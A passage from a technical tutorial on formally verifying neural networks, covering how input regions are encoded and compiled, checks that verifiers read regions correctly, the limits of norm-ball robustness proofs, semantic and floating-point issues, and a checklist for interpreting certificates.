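Any unsafe input has x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, so its squared distance from the disc's centre is at least 1.125. The disc has radius 1, so every unsafe input lies outside it.

Several benchmarks use extra outputs because version 1.0 couldn't express their conditions directly. In an aircraft-taxiing benchmark, the allowed output depends on the input, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes logic formulas whose inputs must be 0 or 1. Its region is a box where each input ranges from 0 to 1, and a second output is positive whenever any input is strictly between 0 and 1. Requiring that output to be at most 0 leaves only the corners of the box, and the largest instances have 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

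### Vehicle: from real-world quantities to network inputs

Both workarounds require us to change the network. The Vehicle compiler rewrites the constraints instead. Suppose a network receives a temperature T as x = (T − 20)/5, and a property should hold for every T from 18 to 26 degrees. The user writes the property in degrees, and the compiler turns it into a query about x:

1. It negates the property, so that "for every T" becomes a search for a T that violates it.
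2. It replaces the call to the network with a new input x and output y, and records the equation x = (T − 20)/5.
3. It solves the equation for T, which gives T = 5x + 20.
4. It substitutes this into the other constraints. The range 18 ≤ T ≤ 26 becomes 18 ≤ 5x + 20 ≤ 26, so x lies between −0.4 and 1.2.
5. It merges repeated calls to the network whose inputs must be equal, and writes the query.

This avoids the normalisation mistakes that can shift or shrink a box. A property may need several queries, so the compiler also records how to combine their answers. Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten collision-avoidance properties into 42 queries in about half a second. For robustness properties, compilation time grew linearly with the number of inputs over the range they tested, from 100 to 6,000.

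The third step needs an equation for every variable that the user introduces. The readings of the two thermometers with a shared drift depend on three variables, so after solving for the two separate errors, the compiler has no equation left for the drift. The algorithm that Daggitt and colleagues describe then stops with an error. The auxiliary variables of the L1 encoding cause the same problem, since only inequalities restrict them. For the thermometers, a linear layer in front of the network still works.

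Vehicle's published algorithm accepts nonlinear constraints, such as those that define an L2 ball, although Daggitt and colleagues note that few solvers do. However, Vehicle's current documentation rules out expressions such as x · x. It also lists Marabou as the only verifier that the compiler can call, but users can export VNN-LIB files for other tools. Running the compile command without an output folder prints the queries, so users can easily compare the final bounds with the intended ones.

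### Checking that the tool used the right region

A tool might skip a constraint it can't handle, or keep only the bounds that the constraint implies, without reporting an error. This could happen with the file format in *TorchVNNLIB*, which stores only a lower and an upper limit for each input, so a converter has to either reject a constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4 or lose it.

Small queries with known answers can reveal these failures. The following tests all use the running network:

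| Possible failure | Region | Unsafe condition | Correct answer | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint ignored | square, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ −3 | y ≥ −10 | unsatisfiable, because the region is empty | satisfiable |
| Constraint replaced by its bounding box | square, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4 | y ≥ 1.5 | unsatisfiable | satisfiable, for example at (1, 1) |
| L2 radius not squared | disc of radius 2 | y ≥ 2.8 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable |
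| Part of a union ignored | [−1, 0] × [−1, 1] or [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] | y ≥ 1.5 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable |

The second test also fails if the tool ignores the constraint, so the first is worth running too. A tool that keeps the implied bounds will pass the first test, because x₁ + x₂ ≤ −3 forces x₁ below −1. Using the disc of radius 1 in the second test checks an L2 constraint in the same way. For the union, running the query twice with the boxes in a different order can reveal whether the tool reads only the first or only the last. An incomplete tool may return "unknown" on any of these queries, which neither confirms nor rules out a failure.

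The last two failures are the more dangerous ones, because they shrink the region and can make an unsafe network appear safe.

We also check every counterexample by substituting the returned input into the original constraints, with no tolerance, and then running the original network on it. If we added a layer in front, we first have to convert z back to x. Rounding alone can make a counterexample fail this check. The 32-bit float closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so an input stored at an upper bound of 0.1 lies just outside the region. Moving it to the next smaller 32-bit float and running the network again shows whether a real counterexample is nearby.

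The organisers of the 2026 competition checked inputs this strictly but allowed an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. A counterexample that needed this allowance earned full points but didn't count against tools that had answered "unsatisfiable". Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Agate, a new tool, compared with one for α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processed them after the search.

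## Judging what an unsatisfiable answer certifies

If the tool has read the region correctly and returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds for this network at every point of the region. The answer doesn't cover any point outside the region, any other property, or a retrained version of the network.

The verified network may be only one part of a system. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes an airborne wildfire detector in which one network picks out suspicious patches of an infrared image and a second decides whether each patch shows a fire. The proofs concern the second network, so they don't cover fires that the first network misses.

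The property may also be weaker than its name suggests. Most robustness queries test whether the label can change, so a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the ball passes. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network classifies correctly. One of the wildfire properties, monotonicity, is meant to ensure that a stronger fire signal does not lower the network's confidence. But each query compares the stronger signals only with the original one. If the confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell to 0.7 as the signal grew, the network would still pass.

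### Empty regions

If a region contains no inputs, every property holds on it. In the running example, suppose we add x₁ ≥ 2 to the square with corners at (±1, ±1). No input satisfies all the constraints, so the query "y ≥ 1.5" is unsatisfiable. So is "y < 1.5", although every output meets one of the two conditions. Such answers are vacuous because they would be the same for any network.

To check that a query isn't unsatisfiable merely because its input region is empty, we drop the unsafe condition and ask whether the region contains any input. The answer should be "satisfiable". For a polytope, this takes one linear program and doesn't involve the network. Often we don't need a solver, because we can substitute the original image into the constraints and confirm that it satisfies them.

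When the input region is a union, we have to check that each piece is nonempty. If we accidentally swap the two bearing limits in one of the boxes of property 6, that box becomes empty. The union as a whole is still nonempty because it contains the other box, so it passes the check, but the proof covers aircraft on only one side.

A region can also contain real numbers but no input that the system could receive. For example, no 8-bit pixel has a brightness level between 242.2 and 242.8.

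### From test points to new inputs

A certified accuracy of 66 percent on 10,000 test images summarises 10,000 separate queries. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that the usual robustness score is an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. If new images come from the same distribution as the test set, the score estimates how often a proof would succeed on them, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. It doesn't show whether the proof would succeed for a particular new image.

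To find out, we have to run a new query around that image. We usually don't know its correct label, so the query can only check whether the network's own label stays the same.

The collision-avoidance properties are more general. Their regions cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds, so a proof applies to any new encounter within those ranges. These regions can be specified because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Nobody knows how to write constraints that describe every photograph of a stop sign, so image queries usually cover small regions around individual photographs.

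### What a proof in one norm says about another

A proof for one ball covers a ball of another shape only if the first contains the second. Croce and Hein show how little this containment can guarantee in practice. They trained digit classifiers in several ways and tested each on 1,000 images with all three norms. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of images the network misclassified, with or without an attack, followed by the percentage the verifiers could not prove safe. The true error lies between the two, and a single number means they are equal.

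| Training | L1, radius 1 | L2, radius 0.3 | L-infinity, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3–100 | 3.1–100 | 88.5–100 |
| Provable robustness for L-infinity | 3.6–100 | 2.8–100 | 4.4 |
| Provable robustness for L2 | 2.4–100 | 2.3–6.6 | 10.3 |
| Wider linear regions for L2 | 4.5–62.3 | 6.7–14.3 | 78.6–99.9 |
| Wider linear regions for L1 and L-infinity | 6.4–20.8 | 6.2–10.4 | 12.4 |

The network in the second row has an error of exactly 4.4 percent for L-infinity, but the verifiers proved nothing about it for L1 or L2. A box of radius 0.1 contains L1 and L2 balls only up to radius 0.1, so the L-infinity proofs don't cover the larger radii in the other columns. Croce and Hein used a weaker bounding method for L1 and L2, and attacks in those norms rarely succeeded, so the upper limits of 100 percent don't mean that the network is vulnerable on every image.

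In other cases, the lack of transfer reflects a real weakness. The network in the fourth row has an error of at most 14.3 percent under L2 perturbations, but L-infinity attacks raised its error to at least 78.6 percent. On traffic signs, a network trained for provable L-infinity robustness had an error of at most 36.6 percent at radius 4/255. L1 attacks of radius 3 raised its error to 87.8 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary network.

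Against ordinary networks, neither the L1 attack nor the L-infinity attack found any image that lay in the other's ball.

Only the training method in the last row gave useful guarantees in all three norms on all four datasets, but it reduced ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network it produced had a test error of 47.0 percent without any attack, compared with 38.9 percent for the network trained for provable L-infinity robustness.

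### Do norm balls contain the right changes?

Even a proof in all three norms may not cover changes that people barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. If a digit image contains a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background, moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The shifted image is at an L-infinity distance of 1, an L2 distance of about 6.3 and an L1 distance of 40, far outside the balls in the table. Enlarging the L-infinity box to include it doesn't help, because a box of radius 1 contains every valid image.

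Large balls, by contrast, can contain images whose correct label differs from the original's. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, the box around every image contains the same uniformly grey image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can't be robust at this radius on both a 3 and a 5 that it classifies correctly.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that the problem already arises at smaller radii. They studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at a radius of 0.4. An automated method altered 100 test images within that radius to make them look like other digits, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of altered and original images:

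| Altered images | At least 70% of people agreed on a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 37% | 63% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier still gave the original label to 96 percent of the automated images. The proofs were valid, but keeping the same label was often a mistake.

Training for robustness can make this problem worse. When a few pixels of an image were changed so that people saw a different digit, an ordinary network matched people's labels 80 percent of the time, while a network designed to resist such changes matched them only 38 percent.

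Gilmer and colleagues also question whether norm balls describe realistic attacks. They could not find a real system in which an attacker's altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

#### The case for norm balls

A centre, a norm and a radius define a norm ball exactly, so different research groups can test their networks on the same queries. Solvers can also handle the constraints it produces, which isn't true of a region such as "all images that people would recognise as a 3".

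Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of similarity to replace the norm would be as hard as the classification task. Such a measure would place every image closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. With one labelled example of each digit, we could then classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Any practical distance is therefore likely to be imperfect.

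Gilmer and colleagues concede that a change that is small enough in any of these norms is invisible. If such a change alters a network's label, the network has a defect, so small norm balls are a reasonable minimum test. This test provides little information about shifts or rotations. Larger radii also need a separate check that every image in the ball should have the same label.

### Regions built from meaning

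We can bound the physical quantities that change the image instead of bounding each pixel. In the monotonicity queries for the wildfire detector, the only input is the strength s of the fire signal, which ranges from 1 to 2. A linear layer in front of the network computes b + s·t, where b is a background image and t is the pattern of the fire. Each image has 1,250 values, but all the images lie on a single line segment.

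Refaeli and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to settle all 2,011 of these queries, each within five minutes. It proved the property for 1,134 images and found counterexamples for 877. Any drop in confidence below the original value counts as a counterexample, even if the network still detects the fire.

Their second property concerns blur, and its query varies four numbers: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel, the amount of blur and the strength of the signal. The detector's output must stay above its alarm threshold for every combination. With a limit of four hours per query, the verifier proved 548 cases, found 212 counterexamples and timed out on 1,251. These also add up to 2,011, although the paper reports 1,698 blur queries elsewhere.

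The blur proofs also depend on a small network that the researchers trained to approximate the sensor manufacturer's blur function, which uses operations that verifiers don't support. The approximation's errors were below the sensor's noise level on the training and validation data, but nobody has proved that they stay this small for every combination of the four numbers. The proofs therefore cover the images that the approximation produces, which may differ slightly from the real sensor's.

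#### Moving the camera

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify networks against camera movements without using an imitation. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a runway or a traffic sign. The method works as follows for a camera that turns sideways:

1. For each pixel in the new view, a formula gives the point in the original image that it comes from.
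2. As the camera turns, that point moves across the original image, so the pixel's value follows a curve. The method samples the curve and fits straight lines close to it from above and below.
3. The curve might cross these lines between samples. A bound on its slope limits how far it can do so, and the method shifts the lines outward by that amount.
4. The verifier receives the lines as functions of the angle. Unlike a box, this keeps the pixels linked, because they all depend on the same angle.

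On a digit classifier, the method verified 76 percent of images for rotations of up to 1 degree, 25 percent for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10 degrees. On a classifier used to tell pilots whether the runway is visible, it verified only 1 percent of test images for rotations of up to 1 degree and 16 percent for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres.

These percentages may understate the networks' robustness, because the space between the lines also contains images that no camera position produces. The results also depend on how the method fills in parts of the scene that the original image doesn't show. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, it certified 34 percent of images when it filled those parts with black and 42 percent when it used a reflection of the image. The method assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing blocks the view.

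An earlier approach, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network so that existing norm-ball verifiers can be applied to the transformation's parameters. According to *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), bound propagation through such transformations often gives loose or uninformative results.

#### Sentences as points

A language classifier first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Like the competition's sentence benchmark, *NLP Verification* (2024) draws a box around the embeddings of a sentence and of variations meant to keep its meaning. These variations can change individual characters, words or the whole sentence.

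Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the variations give the points (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1). The smallest box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. A new paraphrase at (0.45, 0.3) lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it. A sentence with a different meaning might lie inside, at (0.3, 0.2). Other points in the box, such as (0.4, 0.5), may not correspond to any sentence.

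This mismatch between regions of numbers and real sentences is called the embedding gap. *NLP Verification* proposes to measure part of it by generating new variations of sentences and checking how many fall inside the verified regions. The number of solved queries doesn't measure the gap. For example, α,β-CROWN solved every sentence query in the 2026 competition, but this doesn't show how many paraphrases the boxes contain.

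### Real numbers, rounding and pixel grids

Most verifiers model a network as computing with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in either format. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from CPUs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

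Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns its actual outputs on a particular system. To exploit rounding, they built test networks whose behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of addition. All ten verifier configurations they tried missed the harmful behaviour in two of these networks. The results don't show how often rounding matters in ordinary networks.

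In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested both kinds of network with a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and uses a bound on how quickly the network's outputs can change with L2 distance. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over 8-bit images found none at the radii researchers normally use.

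Murray then changed the networks' biases in a way that has almost no effect in exact arithmetic but greatly amplifies rounding errors. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certificates barely changed. The search now found counterexamples for 0.25 percent of the certified digit images (24), 2.5 percent of the certified clothing images (204) and 7.9 percent of the certified CIFAR-10 images (370). Rounding is therefore usually negligible in a normally trained network, but a proof in real arithmetic can't rule out that it matters in a given network.

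#### Leaving room for rounding

One solution is to prove a slightly stronger property. Suppose rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.001 anywhere in the disc of radius 1. The query "y ≥ 1.499" is unsatisfiable in real arithmetic because the largest exact output is √2, or about 1.414. The deployed output therefore stays below 1.5.

The limit on the rounding error must hold throughout the region, so measuring the error at the centre is not enough. Murray derives such a limit for fully connected networks and requires the certified margin to exceed it. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate for which the searches had found a counterexample, and took only milliseconds per image.

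Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks. It notes that earlier attempts to use such tools on neural networks had mixed results.

#### Inputs that lie on a grid

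An 8-bit image can take only 256 values per pixel, so the valid images form a grid within the query's real-valued input region. An unsatisfiable answer for the whole region therefore also holds for the valid images, apart from rounding in the network. A counterexample, however, may lie between grid points and so not be a valid image.

In the running example, suppose the inputs come from a sensor that reports only multiples of 0.7. On the square, each input can then be −0.7, 0 or 0.7. The largest output is 1.4, at (0.7, 0.7), so no sensor reading is unsafe. The real-valued query "y ≥ 1.5" is still satisfiable, at (1, 1).

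One can check a counterexample by rounding it to the nearest valid image in the region and running the network again. If the unsafe condition still holds, the rounded image is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the query over valid images remains undecided, because another valid image in the region may be unsafe. Trying them all is impossible even for small images. With a radius of 8 brightness levels, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so a 784-pixel image has up to about 10⁹⁶⁵ versions.

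### Finding the part of a region where the property holds

A single counterexample makes a query satisfiable even if the property holds almost everywhere else. Preimage methods give more detail. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so the preimage of the safe outputs is the part of the region where the property holds.

Computing the preimage exactly can require a separate polytope for each activation pattern. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the preimage from inside and outside with collections of non-overlapping polytopes. It starts with a box and uses bound propagation to find linear bounds on the output. Inputs for which the bounds prove the property form an inner approximation. To improve the result, it splits the region on an input or a ReLU and repeats the calculation on each part.

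In the running query, the earlier bound for the whole square, y ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, proves that the output is below 1.5 wherever x₁ + x₂ < 1, which covers 87.5 percent of the square. In the upper right quarter, the tighter bound y ≤ x₁ + x₂ proves safety wherever x₁ + x₂ < 1.5, which raises the share of the square proved safe to 96.9 percent.

A lower bound on the output identifies inputs that are certainly unsafe. In the upper right quarter, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most ½(x₁ − x₂) + ½. It follows that

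y ≥ ¾x₁ + 1¼x₂ − ¼.

The right-hand side is at least 1.5 in a triangle at the corner (1, 1) that covers 0.8 percent of the square, so the unsafe share is between 0.8 and 3.1 percent. The exact figure is 2.6 percent, and further splits would narrow the range.

Zhang and colleagues also use inner approximations to prove quantitative properties, for example that a network gives the desired output on at least 90 percent of a region. Their example is a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots according to its position. If the inner approximation covers 90 percent of the first lot, the property holds. An outer approximation can't prove this, because it may include positions where the network chooses another lot.

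Their definition requires the region to have positive volume, which excludes empty regions. It also excludes boxes with fixed inputs, unless we measure volume over only the inputs that can vary. As with the partial results for a union, 90 percent of the volume corresponds to a 90 percent probability only if inputs are uniformly distributed over the region.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

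1. Does the proof cover the exact network in use, including its preprocessing and any compression? Which parts of the system does it leave out?
2. What are the final bounds in the original units? Does a known valid input satisfy them, and is every piece of a union nonempty?
3. What does the unsafe condition rule out? An unchanged label may still be wrong.
4. Which norm and radius does the proof use? Does a claim about another norm concern a ball that lies inside the verified region?
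5. Should every input in the region have the same label or meet the same requirement? For images, it helps to look at the most extreme examples.
6. If an approximation generates the inputs, has anyone proved a limit on its error?
7. How many queries did the verifier prove, disprove and leave undecided, and how did the researchers choose the inputs at the centres?
8. Is the proved margin larger than any rounding error that the deployed network could make within the region?
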